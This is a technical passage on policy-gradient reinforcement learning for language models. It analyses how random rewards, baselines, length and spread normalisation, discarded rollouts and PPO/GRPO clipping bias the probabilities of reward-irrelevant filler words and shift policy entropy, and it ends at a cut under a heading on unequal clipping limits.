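The same noise changes a policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over its options. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is largest when p = 1/2 and zero when p is 0 or 1.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated how it changes when the reward is a coin flip that ignores the answer. A common approximation, which looks only at effects proportional to the learning rate, predicts no change at all, because a random reward has no correlation with how probable the answer was. Their Theorem 4.1 keeps the effects proportional to the square of the learning rate. For unclipped training, the expected change in entropy in one step is then proportional to

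−α² Φ (1 − 2^(1−G)) / G

The last factor reflects the group size, including the small chance that all G coin flips agree and produce no update. The factor Φ depends on how lopsided the policy is. For two options it is

Φ = 1 + (1 − 2p) log(p / (1 − p))

which is positive when the larger probability is below about 0.824 and negative when it is above. Random rewards thus lower the entropy of a fairly balanced choice, on average, and raise the entropy of a very lopsided one.

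A plot of entropy against the log-odds shows why. The curve is bell-shaped and peaks at even odds. Near the peak it bends downwards, so small random steps with zero mean reduce entropy on average. Farther out it bends upwards, so the same steps increase entropy on average. The bend changes direction at log-odds of ±1.54, or probabilities of 0.824 and 0.176. Chen and colleagues use a natural-gradient type of update, but this argument requires only small zero-mean steps in the log-odds, so the threshold is the same for plain REINFORCE.

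At 0.7, "So" is below the threshold. Its average probability falls slightly, towards one half, and the average entropy also falls. This can happen because entropy depends on where individual runs end up. If half the runs have "So" at 0.6 and half at 0.8, the average probability is still 0.7, but the average entropy is 0.587, compared with 0.611 for a run that stays at 0.7. Training has a much smaller effect than this illustration. With groups of eight, 1,000 steps of plain REINFORCE are expected to reduce average entropy by about 0.018.

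Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on coin-flip rewards with groups of 16. Without clipping, its entropy rose. This fits the theorem, since a language model gives many of its next tokens very high probability. In smaller simulations, entropy also rose from a lopsided starting policy but not from a more balanced one. The match with the large model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theorem describes one small step on a single isolated choice. In a network, every step changes many choices at once because they share weights.

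### Constant rewards and the choice of baseline

The choice of baseline can also change the path that training takes. For example, if every answer to a task earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn. With the mean reward as the baseline, every advantage is zero, so the policy doesn't change.

Without a baseline, and with a learning rate of 0.1, writing "Thus" once raises its probability from 0.300 to 0.330, and writing "So" lowers it to 0.288. A word that happens to be sampled often early on appears more often afterwards, and each appearance raises its probability again, which resembles Skinner's loop. The expected change in the logit is still zero at every step, but the movement is large. With a group of eight, each logit's update has a standard deviation of 0.162, twice that from coin-flip rewards with a baseline of 0.5. After 1,000 steps, about two-thirds of runs would have the probability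 of "Thus" between 0.13 and 0.54, even though all answers to the task are equally good.

Part of this comes from the extra variance. To separate variance from other effects, we can compare two bad baselines for the same task, 0 and 2, which make the advantage always +1 and always −1, respectively. After a single rollout, the logit of "So" changes as follows.

| Word sampled | Probability | Change with baseline 0 | Change with baseline 2 |
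| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "So" | 0.7 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| "Thus" | 0.3 | −0.07 | +0.07 |

Both baselines give a mean change of zero and the same variance. But with the low baseline, the most common change is a small push towards the word the model already prefers, and with the high baseline it is a small push away from that word.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call the first pattern committal behaviour and the second non-committal. They showed the difference on a three-armed bandit with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy began with a probability of about 88% on the worst arm, 12% on the middle one and 0.6% on the best, and learned by natural policy gradient. They plotted 15 runs with the baseline that minimised the variance of the updates, 15 with a baseline 0.5 higher and 15 with one 0.5 lower. The higher and lower baselines raise the variance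 by the same amount. With the higher baseline, every run ended on the best arm. With the lower one, the policies quickly became nearly certain, and some settled on the middle arm. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended on the middle arm. The researchers proved that this can happen at any learning rate, although with another baseline, which has more variance, the policy is certain to reach the best arm.

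In a simpler test with two arms, the rewards were 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1, so even the zero-reward arm had a positive advantage whenever the policy chose it. The number of runs out of 100 that ended on the zero-reward arm rose from 5 to 14 to 22 as the learning rate increased.

The arms in these experiments differ in value. If early luck can outweigh a real difference in reward, it can certainly decide between "So" and "Thus", which earn the same reward. But the most dramatic results are for the natural policy gradient, and plain REINFORCE is less prone to getting stuck.

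### How fast a method commits to one choice

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) made this difference precise in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. They consider a policy that happens to sample the same action at every step. If the total probability of all other actions shrinks like 1/t^κ after t steps, the method's committal rate is κ. They assume positive rewards and, for the basic methods, no baseline.

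Plain REINFORCE with a softmax has a committal rate of 1. Each repetition adds less to the logit, because the score is proportional to the probability left for the alternatives. The natural policy gradient has an infinite rate, because each repetition adds at least a fixed amount to the logit, so the probability of the alternatives shrinks exponentially. In the running example, with a constant reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, 100 consecutive rollouts with "So" would leave "Thus" with a probability of about 5% under plain REINFORCE and about 1 in 80,000 under the natural policy gradient.

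The dividing line is a rate of 1, where the chance of sampling another action at step t is proportional to 1/t. The sum of these chances over all steps is infinite, so the streak ends with probability 1. If the chance falls exponentially instead, the sum is finite, and the streak has a positive probability of never ending. Mei and colleagues proved that a method is certain to find the best action only if its rate is at most 1 for every inferior action. The two-action learner that Williams discussed, which always ends up repeating one choice, exceeds this limit. It adjusts the probability itself in fixed proportions, so the probability of the other action shrinks exponentially during a streak.

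*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that plain REINFORCE converges to the best arm even with a constant learning rate, provided the rate is small enough, because it never stops sampling any arm. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to constant learning rates of any size. In these bandit settings, chance therefore cannot permanently keep REINFORCE from settling on the best arm. Both proofs assume that no two arms have the same average reward, so they don't establish what happens when choices are equally good.

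*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) states that, without a penalty for leaving the starting policy, REINFORCE and GRPO will eventually put all probability on one of several equally good arms. The proof relies on the odds against the leading arm shrinking on average at each step, which is false when only equally good arms remain. The expected change in the log-odds is then zero, and because the exponential function is convex, the average odds against the leader grow slightly. For two such arms under plain REINFORCE, the log-odds is a random walk whose steps are bounded and don't die out at any finite value, so it eventually swings arbitrarily far in both directions. The policy spends ever longer periods close to one arm or the other without settling permanently. In a training run of ordinary length, a very long stay would be hard to distinguish from a permanent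 one.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural policy gradient finds the best arm with certainty when the policy's true average reward is subtracted as a baseline. The baseline makes the updates less aggressive, since an inferior arm that the policy keeps choosing no longer has a positive advantage every time. It does not work by reducing the variance of the updates, which is unbounded with or without it. When rewards are noisy, the proof also sets the learning rate in proportion to the gap between the chosen arm's true average reward and the policy's. For equally good arms this learning rate is zero, which would stop the random walk, but a trainer does not know the true averages and so cannot set it.

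GRPO's baseline falls short of this ideal inside an answer, because the group mean stays fixed while the model's chance of success changes from prefix to prefix. With a group mean of 0.5, 90% of updates raise the probability of whichever word the model has just written at a prefix where it succeeds 90% of the time, and 90% lower it at a prefix where it succeeds 10% of the time. Filler that follows good work therefore gets mostly committal updates, and filler that follows a mistake gets mostly non-committal ones. The mean and variance of the update are still the same at both prefixes. With plain REINFORCE and small steps, the difference hardly affects where the policy ends up, because the spread of the random walk over thousands of updates depends almost entirely on the variance. It matters more for methods that take large steps when the policy is already nearly certain.

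## Normalising by length or spread, and discarding rollouts

GRPO divides the advantage by the spread of the group's rewards and by the length of the answer. Many trainers also discard some groups or answers. Each of these steps changes W, the number that multiplies a token's score. By the general rule, the expected update to a choice is still zero as long as the average of W, given the prefix, is the same whichever token the policy picks.

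| Modification | Bias for reward-independent choices | Bias for merely uncorrelated choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own reward included in the group mean | None | None |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | None | Possible |
| Division by answer length | If the choice affects length | If the choice affects length |
| Equal-reward groups discarded | None | None |
| Overlong answers discarded | If the choice affects how often answers hit the limit | Same |

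For the first row, the learning rate can absorb the factor of (G − 1)/G, as Liu, Chen and colleagues note (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025). Schwab proves that the same factor appears when the trainer also divides by length, provided the rollouts are independent and identically distributed (*Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, 2026).

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

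Dividing by the standard deviation σ cannot favour "So" over "Thus", because the choice between them is independent of reward. Liu and colleagues object to the division because it gives extra weight to very easy or very hard prompts, where rewards hardly vary. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a prompt with success rate q has a weight of about q(1 − q) in the update without the division and √(q(1 − q)) with it. The division therefore raises the weight of a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time from 19% to 44% of the weight of one that it solves half the time. This changes which problems the model learns most from, but on any one prompt the extra weight applies equally to both words.

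Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards enlarges the random walk. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lone success among n rollouts gets an advantage of √(n − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight. On a prompt with a 99% success rate, the update to the logit of "Thus" has a standard deviation of about 0.045 with the division and 0.016 without it.

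With graded rewards, a token choice can change the spread of the rewards without changing their mean, and dividing by the spread then biases the gradient estimate. Suppose the reward is the fraction of tests that a program passes. Token a leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while token b always leads to a reward of 0.1. Both average 0.1, so the true policy gradient is zero.

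In a group of two, dividing by σ turns the advantages into +1 for the higher reward and −1 for the lower, however large the gap. (*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the general form: when all the other rollouts in a group share one reward, the remaining advantage depends only on whether its reward is higher or lower.) If one rollout contains a and the other b, the average advantage of a is

0.1 × (+1) + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

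Without the division, a would have an advantage of +0.45 one time in ten and −0.05 nine times in ten, which averages zero.

This is a strong bias. A word with a 60% chance of a right answer, paired with one that has a 50% chance, would average only +0.1. The bias can even outweigh a difference in expected reward. If b always earned 0.05, a's expected reward would be twice b's, but a would still average −0.8. In pairs, the division favours whichever option more often earns the higher reward, even if that option is riskier. If a earned 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, and b always earned 0.9, a would average +0.8.

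Larger groups weaken the effect. In a group of eight with four rollouts of each type, the average advantage of a is −0.56, and in very large groups it approaches zero because σ hardly depends on any single rollout. The effect cannot occur when every reward is 0 or 1, because a choice that is uncorrelated with reward is then also independent of it.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

A word can change the length of an answer without changing its reward, which makes the division by length a more serious problem. Consider a prefix from which the model succeeds 80% of the time, with a baseline of 0.5, so that the average advantage is +0.3 after either word. If "So" leads to answers of 100 tokens and "Thus" to answers of 200, the average weight on the score is 0.3/100 = 0.0030 after "So" and 0.0015 after "Thus". The expected update to the logit of "So" is

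0.7 × 0.3 × (0.0030 − 0.0015) = +0.000315

The number is small only because the division shrinks every weight. If both words led to 150 tokens, "So" would have to succeed about 22 percentage points more often than "Thus" to get the same push.

If the prefix has a success rate of 20% instead, the average advantage becomes −0.3. The average weight is −0.0015 for "Thus" and −0.0030 for the alternative, so training penalises "Thus" less and its logit rises. Liu and colleagues describe the same pattern for whole answers, where GRPO favours shorter correct answers and longer incorrect ones.

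The baseline now affects the direction of the update, which it did not do under plain REINFORCE. For answers of length L to one prompt, Schwab writes the expected update as

∇E[R/L] − b ∇E[1/L]

Because of the division by length, the baseline b multiplies the gradient of the average inverse length instead of the gradient of a constant, which is zero. In the running example, a baseline of 0.8 at the good prefix would make the average advantage zero and remove the bias. PPO's value network is trained to supply such a baseline, so the bias should be smaller in PPO. Some may remain, because Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations of PPO also divide by answer length, although the published PPO objective does not.

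Schwab also gives a case in which the division lowers the chance of success. A model chooses among a wrong answer of 100 tokens (probability 0.1), a right answer of one token (0.1) and a right answer of 100 tokens (0.8). The two right answers earn the same reward, but the expected update raises the short one's logit by 0.0090 and lowers the long one's by 0.0071. The wrong answer's logit falls by only 0.0019. The wrong answer becomes more likely because the long right answer held most of the probability and its logit falls further.

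The reversal requires an extreme difference in length, about 33 to 1 in this example. In a simulation of a longer process, training with the division lost reward at first but later overtook training without it. Schwab also proves that the reversal cannot occur if all right answers have one length and all wrong answers another. The reward would then determine the length, so a choice independent of reward could not affect it.

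### When the length effects cancel

A model chooses between "So" and "Thus" after many different prefixes. At a point that every answer to a prompt passes through, the prefixes' success rates average out to the prompt's success rate. The group mean, used as the baseline, estimates this rate, so prefixes above the baseline balance those below it. If half the prefixes have a success rate of 80% and half have 20%, their expected updates are +0.000315 and −0.000315. These add up to zero for a network that applies the same preference between the two words after every prefix.

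The two pushes cancel only if the lengths are the same at good and bad prefixes. If "So" and "Thus" led to 400 and 500 tokens at the bad prefix, the push towards "Thus" there would be only a tenth as strong as the push towards "So" at the good one, and the shared preference would shift towards "So". The pushes also don't cancel if the network can tell good prefixes from bad ones, because it can then learn to write "So" after correct work and "Thus" after a mistake.

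*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar sign flip between training steps, in which training favours shorter answers when accuracy is high and longer ones when it is low. According to the paper, the effect is minor in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole answer.

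A correlation between length and correctness does not by itself produce a bias. *Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens answers when, and only when, correct rollouts are longer than incorrect ones. This is too strong as a claim about the expected update, even without the division by length. Wrong answers may be long because the model is already stuck. Stopping and continuing then have the same low chance of success, so the expected update to the choice between them is zero.

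Liu and colleagues tested a version of GRPO without either division, which they call Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by each answer's length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with both methods. Answers grew longer under both while the reward was rising. Once the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. Incorrect answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

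The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by σ. But dividing by length should produce long wrong answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO's averaging wrote longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right. Hard problems probably explain part of such a gap, since they call for longer answers and cause more mistakes with or without the division.

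These experiments measured length and accuracy, not the frequency of particular words, but they are still relevant to filler because a phrase such as "let me check again" lengthens an answer even when it changes nothing else. Dividing by length favours such a phrase when the expected reward from the prefix is below the baseline, and disfavours it when the expected reward is above.

Dividing by length can also discourage useful text. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a model lists the objects in a crowded image. A good answer with about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops before listing them all may be a tenth as long. Each token in the shorter answer then gets about ten times the weight. Early in training, the short answers were also more likely to have positive advantages, which pushed the model towards listing fewer objects.

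### Phrases that every answer shares

When every rollout in a group opens with the same phrase, the updates to that phrase cancel under plain group-mean training. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that this cancellation generally fails when the weights differ between answers. Suppose eight rollouts open with "Let me think", four are right with 100 tokens each, and four are wrong with 200. Without the division by σ, the advantages are ±0.5, and the total weight on the phrase is

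4 × 0.5/100 − 4 × 0.5/200 = +0.01

so the update reinforces the phrase. If the right answers were the longer ones, it would do the opposite.

Fontana and colleagues call this a systematic bias, but a nonzero total in one group does not imply a nonzero expected update. Suppose the model opens with "Let me think" 99% of the time and with "We need" otherwise, and right answers are shorter than wrong ones by the same amount after both openings. The average weight is then the same positive number for both openings, so the expected update is zero.

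In this case, the division makes most updates committal, as in training on positive rewards without a baseline. The phrase gains a little probability in most batches and loses a lot in a few. The updates favour or disfavour the phrase on average only if the choice of opening affects the length of the answers or how length correlates with correctness.

### Other ways of averaging over tokens

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. A rollout's own length still affects this total, but only slightly. If 15 of 16 rollouts have 150 tokens each, the total is 2,350 when the last rollout has 100 tokens and 2,450 when it has 200. The weights after "So" and "Thus" then differ by about 4% instead of by a factor of two. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, which removes the difference.

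*Balanced Aggregation* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that averaging over all tokens has its own bias: when wrong answers are longer than right ones, they contribute more to the total update. But this is harmless for token choices that are independent of reward, because plain REINFORCE also gives every token in a long answer the full advantage, and its expected update to such choices is zero.

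Their alternative averages over the tokens of right answers and of wrong answers separately, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. If a group contains only one right answer, this means dividing by that answer's length, so the dependence on length returns. In their experiments with two models and two sets of training problems, the method still had the highest accuracy at the end of training in three of the four settings, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points over the next best. A less biased update therefore does not always train the most accurate model.

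### Discarding groups and answers

When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Discarding it therefore creates no bias for any choice, although filling the batch with other groups changes how much each prompt counts. Such groups are common on hard prompts. Pu and colleagues calculate that, for a prompt with a 5% success rate, a group of eight rollouts contains both right and wrong answers only 34% of the time, and a group of 32 does so 81% of the time.

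*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) may seem to contradict this. It proves that among mixed groups, the advantages are too low on average for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. For example, with a success rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, the group mean averages 0.176 among mixed groups.

Yang and colleagues also state that the error is zero when all groups count. A wrong answer in a mixed group has an average advantage of −0.168 instead of −0.1. But only 52% of wrong answers land in mixed groups, and the rest have an advantage of zero, so the average over all wrong answers is −0.0875, which is 7/8 of −0.1. Right answers almost always land in mixed groups, and their average advantage is 0.7875, which is 7/8 of 0.9. The only change to either average is the factor of (G − 1)/G.

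Even within mixed groups, the error depends only on rewards, so it is the same after "So" as after "Thus". Dividing by σ neither removes the error nor makes it depend on the word. Yang and colleagues propose a correction that adjusts each prompt's weight according to its difficulty, and it improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The correction addresses how much a model learns from hard prompts, not whether it picks up useless wording.

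A trainer may also discard individual rollouts. CPPO, one of the ten methods that Fontana and colleagues compare, ignores those whose advantages are close to zero. This rule depends only on rewards, so it does not bias choices that are independent of reward. With graded rewards, though, it could bias choices that are uncorrelated with reward but not independent of it.

Dropping answers because they are too long can do harm. An answer that reaches the length limit stops without a final result and normally earns a reward of 0. Some trainers leave such answers out of the update because the reasoning may have been sound up to that point. Suppose that at some prefix the next word can be "So" or "Thus", and 72% of answers are right after either word. After "So", 18% are wrong and 10% reach the limit. After "Thus", 8% are wrong and 20% reach the limit.

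With a baseline of 0.5, both words have an average advantage of +0.22 if all answers count. If the trainer gives overlong answers a weight of zero, the averages become

"So": 0.72 × 0.5 − 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.27

"Thus": 0.72 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.32

The expected update to the logit of "Thus" is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.05 = +0.0105, half of what a real ten-point advantage in success rate would produce. Each dropped answer would have contributed −0.5, so the word that leads to more dropped answers gains. It gains at both good and bad prefixes, so the effect does not cancel between them as the effect of dividing by length can.

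The same problem can arise without a deliberate rule if a trainer fills each batch with whichever rollouts finish first, because short answers are more likely to get in. A word that shortens answers then gains probability at prefixes above the baseline and loses it at prefixes below, even if the trainer never divides by length. Schwab warns against applying the usual formulas to batches selected by completion time.

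## Clipping in PPO and GRPO

Clipping makes W depend directly on the token, because the clip rule uses the probability ratio ρ, which can differ between "So" and "Thus" even when the reward is the same.

Clipping has no effect on the first update after the model generates a batch of rollouts, because every ratio is still 1. The ratios change as the trainer takes more steps on the same batch, either by reusing the rollouts or by splitting the batch into minibatches and updating the policy after each one.

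### What the clip switches off

The clip stops an update only when the ratio has already moved beyond the clipping range in the direction of that update, where the objective is constant and so has no gradient. If the ratio has moved in the opposite direction, the update still applies. For example, a positive advantage still raises the probability of a token whose ratio has fallen to 0.5, and a negative advantage still lowers the probability of a token whose ratio has risen to 2.

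| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average if advantages are random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 − ε | Raises the token | No update | Upward |
| Between the limits | Raises the token | Lowers the token | Zero |
| Above 1 + ε | No update | Lowers the token | Downward |

Outside the limits, the only updates that survive are those that bring the ratio back towards 1.

### The bias under random rewards

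Without the clip, the ratio would keep the expected update to a reward-independent choice at zero, even on old rollouts. The old policy chose token a with probability π_old(a), and the gradient of the ratio is ∇π(a)/π_old(a). Their product is ∇π(a), which sums to zero over the vocabulary.

Suppose each reward is determined by a coin flip, independent of the answer. The advantage then averages zero, so its positive and negative parts have the same average size. Let m be the average of the positive part, counting every negative advantage as 0. For example, if the advantage is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, m is 0.25.

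For a token above the upper limit, the clip removes the positive advantages, so the average weight that remains is −m. For a token below the lower limit it is +m. Leaving out the division by length, the expected update at a prefix is therefore

m [ Σ ∇π(a) over tokens with ρ < 1 − ε, minus Σ ∇π(a) over tokens with ρ > 1 + ε ]

Training raises the total probability of the tokens that have fallen too far and lowers that of the tokens that have risen too far, even though the rewards contain no information. This doesn't require symmetric advantages. If the reward is 1 only 30% of the time, positive advantages are rarer but larger, so they still balance the negative ones on average.

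The derivation assumes that the advantage is independent of the ratio. This holds if the trainer uses each rollout once, in the same minibatch as the rest of its group. If the trainer reuses rollouts, a token's positive advantage may have helped raise its ratio above the upper limit. Fewer of the tokens above the limit then have negative advantages, which would lower their ratios, so the average push keeps its direction but becomes weaker.

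### Why likely tokens gain

Clipping can shift the policy over successive batches, even though it pulls every ratio back towards 1, its value at the start of the batch. This is because ratios in the next batch are measured from a new starting policy, and the upper and lower clipping limits do not pull equally hard.

With ε = 0.2, "Thus" starts at 0.3 and has its limits at 0.36 and 0.24. Those are equally far away in probability. Training, however, moves logits, and in log-odds the upper limit is 0.27 away and the lower one 0.31. Suppose the first few updates shift the log-odds of "Thus" by 0.29, up or down with equal chance. An upward shift takes the probability to 0.364, which is past the limit. A downward shift takes it to 0.243, which is not. With advantages of ±0.5, the next expected update to the logit of "Thus" is

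−0.25 × 0.364 × 0.636 = −0.058

in the first case and zero in the second. On average "Thus" loses, and "So", the word the model already preferred, gains.

Rarer tokens do worse. A token with probability 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, a distance of 0.19 in log-odds, and its lower limit at 0.016, a distance of 0.23. The push back is also about 49% stronger just past the upper limit than just past the lower one, because its size depends on the token's current probability. For both reasons, using the same ε on both sides works against unlikely tokens.

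Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Rewards* that clipping can strengthen what a model already tends to do, even when the rewards contain no information. Their slides give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. The upper limit on its probability is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can't reach, so clipping never removes an update that raises it. Clipping can remove updates that lower the probability once it has dropped below 0.68. Shao, Li and colleagues conclude that the bias on this token is never negative.

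The analysis so far covers only the likely token's own contribution. If the only alternative starts at a probability of 0.15, the clip also pushes the alternative back up whenever it falls below 0.12, which lowers the likely token's probability. The net effect depends on how often and how strongly each limit acts, and the asymmetry in log-odds makes it favour the likely token.

Likely tokens also reach their clipping limits less often because their ratios hardly change. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of Shao's, notes this in the Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. With two options, an update that raises the chosen token's log-probability by 0.1 when its probability is 0.02 would raise it by only about 0.002 when its probability is 0.85. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens* (2025) reports the same imbalance in a real network, where the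 least likely tokens produced disproportionately large gradients during GRPO training.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested for the bias on a bandit with two arms that are equally good on average. REINFORCE did not drift towards either arm, but GRPO drifted towards whichever one the starting policy had favoured. GRPO differs from REINFORCE in more than clipping, because it also divides advantages by the spread of rewards. If both arms have the same distribution of rewards, that division cannot favour either, so clipping is the likely cause.

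With real rewards, the balance between the limits also depends on the chance that the answer will succeed. If the model succeeds 90% of the time from a given prefix and the group mean is 0.5, the advantage is +0.5 in 90% of samples and -0.5 in the rest. The upper limit then removes an average of 0.45 from the weight of a token that has passed it, while the lower limit removes only 0.05 in the other direction. So after correct steps, clipping mainly holds back unusual wording that has become more common. After a mistake that leaves a 10% chance of success, the proportions reverse, and clipping mainly restores wording that has become less common. This should make a model's filler more uniform after correct steps than after wrong ones, even though the filler doesn't affect the reward.

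### Opposite effects on entropy

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how the two clipping limits affect a policy's entropy. Clip-low is the lower limit, which acts on negative advantages, and clip-high is the upper limit, which acts on positive ones. To first order in the learning rate, the change in entropy at a prefix has three parts, one from the rewards, one from clip-low and one from clip-high. The reward part is zero when rewards are random.

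The other two are easiest to read for the natural policy gradient. Call −log π(a) the surprisal of a token. It is high for unlikely tokens, and its average over the policy is the entropy H. The expected change in entropy is then proportional to

P_low (S_low − H) − P_high (S_high − H)

P_low is the total current probability of the tokens below the lower limit, and S_low is their average surprisal. P_high and S_high are the same quantities for the tokens above the upper limit. If the tokens outside the limits are more surprising than average, clip-low raises entropy by restoring their probability, and clip-high lowers entropy by keeping their probability down. The formula for plain policy gradients has the same structure but gives extra weight to more likely tokens.

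In the running example, "Thus" has a probability of 0.364. Its surprisal of 1.01 is higher than the entropy of 0.66, so clip-high lowers the entropy. Under other policies, clip-high can raise the entropy. If "So" rose from 0.7 past its upper limit of 0.84, for example, clip-high would push down the more common word and raise the entropy.

Park and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that one token holds nearly all the probability, which they call the heavy-head assumption. With ε at 0.2, a token that starts above 0.833 can never pass the upper limit, since 0.833 × 1.2 is about 1 and a probability can't exceed 1. Their proof needs a higher starting probability, because every remaining token must also be more surprising than average. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a small learning rate, the theorem requires the top token to have a probability of about 98.7%. The researchers measured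 how often the most likely token reaches various probabilities.

| Model and problems | At least 0.70 | At least 0.90 | At least 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, grade-school mathematics, before training | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| The same model after 360 training steps | 97% | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, grade-school mathematics, before training | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Llama3-70B, grade-school mathematics, before training | 80% | 66% | 50% |
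| Llama3-70B, hard science questions, before training | 90% | 82% | 70% |

The last column comes closest to the condition in the proof, so the assumption holds at half or more of the positions in an answer. It doesn't hold where the model gives substantial probability to more than one token, such as 0.7 to one and 0.3 to another.

The theorem also covers only a single update from one sampled token, with logits that no other prefix shares, and it shows only that neither effect has the wrong sign. Both effects can still be zero. For example, at a learning rate of 0.1, with an advantage of ±1 and a top token with probability 0.99, an update from that token changes no ratio by more than about 0.2%, so no ratio reaches a clipping limit and both effects are zero. In a real network the ratios move further, because thousands of other tokens change the same weights. The evidence for the two effects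 therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

#### Training on coin flips

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with coin-flip rewards, averaging three runs per setting. Tightening the lower limit raised entropy, and tightening the upper limit reduced it. With both at the usual 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect and entropy fell, as the unequal distances in log-odds would suggest. Entropy rose when they removed only the upper limit. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model did not change the direction of these effects.

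With equal limits, entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models. It fell whether the random reward equaled 1 in 30% of cases, equaled 1 in 70% of cases, or was drawn from a normal distribution. But random rewards improve accuracy in only some of these model families.

For contrast, the researchers used a randomly initialized Qwen2.5-1.5B, so that all tokens were about equally likely. Every token then has a surprisal close to H, and both brackets in the formula are close to zero. They had to narrow the limits to 0.02 because almost nothing reached them at 0.2. Over 30 passes through the data, the entropy varied by only about 0.00005, with either limit or with both. This agrees with the theory, but it is a weak test because entropy is at its maximum when all tokens are equally likely, and small policy changes of any kind barely affect it near that maximum.

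#### A matched comparison

Most of these comparisons are between whole training runs, where changing the clipping limits also changes the rollouts the model later generates. The most informative experiment avoids this. Park and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B partway through training on real rewards and made one update with AdamW, the usual optimizer for training language models. They then copied the model, optimizer state and data into four branches and made a second update in each. One branch used no clipping, one used only the lower limit, one used only the upper limit, and one used both. They then measured the entropy of all four models on the same prefixes. They repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and rollouts, totaling 396,687 tokens.

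| Limit added | Other limit off | Other limit on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower (clip-low) | +0.00054 | +0.00064 |
| Upper (clip-high) | −0.00157 | −0.00148 |

Both limits together lowered the entropy by about 0.0009 in one update. The upper limit had two to three times the effect of the lower one. The four branches differed only in the clip, so the clip caused the differences between them. These differences appeared in a full network with shared weights and a realistic optimizer. However, the experiment measures the average over all tokens and does not separate useful choices from useless ones. With real rewards, some of the rare tokens that the upper limit holds back would have improved the answer.

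### How much a small correction matters

Chen and colleagues argue that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards, clipping was active on 0.1% of tokens on average and never on more than 0.2%. They also compared the unclipped sum of ρA over all tokens in an answer with the amount by which the upper limit changes that sum. For their training settings, they calculated that the expected absolute size of the sum is at least 17 times that of the change.

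The ratio doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares absolute sizes and ignores signs. Under random rewards, the raw term is as likely to be positive as negative, so it cancels out in the expected update. The correction pushes in the same direction every time. If the raw term were 17 times larger but random in sign, its typical total would grow with the square root of the number of updates, while a steady correction's total would grow in proportion to the number of updates. The two totals would be equal after about 290 updates. Park and colleagues made 16 updates per batch of rollouts, so they would pass that point after 19 batches.

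This calculation favors the correction, since 17 is only a lower bound on the ratio and the direction of the push will vary somewhat from update to update. But 17 is a poor guide to how fast the bias accumulates. The bound compares values of the objective, while training follows the gradient. When a token with an advantage of 1 has a ratio of 1.21, the clip reduces the objective by only 0.01 but removes the token's gradient entirely. Chen and colleagues also insert the trainer's learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, into a formula where the step size acts directly on token probabilities. In the real model, it acts on billions of weights, each of which affects many tokens.

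Chen and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence that rare clipping can matter. With the same model and the same coin-flip rewards, entropy rose without clipping and fell steadily with it. At the average clipping rate of 0.1%, a 4,096-token answer contains about four clipped tokens, and that was enough to reverse the trend. Chen and colleagues accept this effect on entropy but deny that it explains why random rewards sometimes improve accuracy. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) find both Chen and colleagues' explanation of those gains and the clipping explanation incomplete.

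The effect on entropy is the relevant one for "So" and "Thus", because a policy can lose entropy by using its most common filler word more consistently, whether or not it solves more problems. The bias works against rare tokens, so it is unlikely to spread a word that the model initially used rarely.

### Unequal limits

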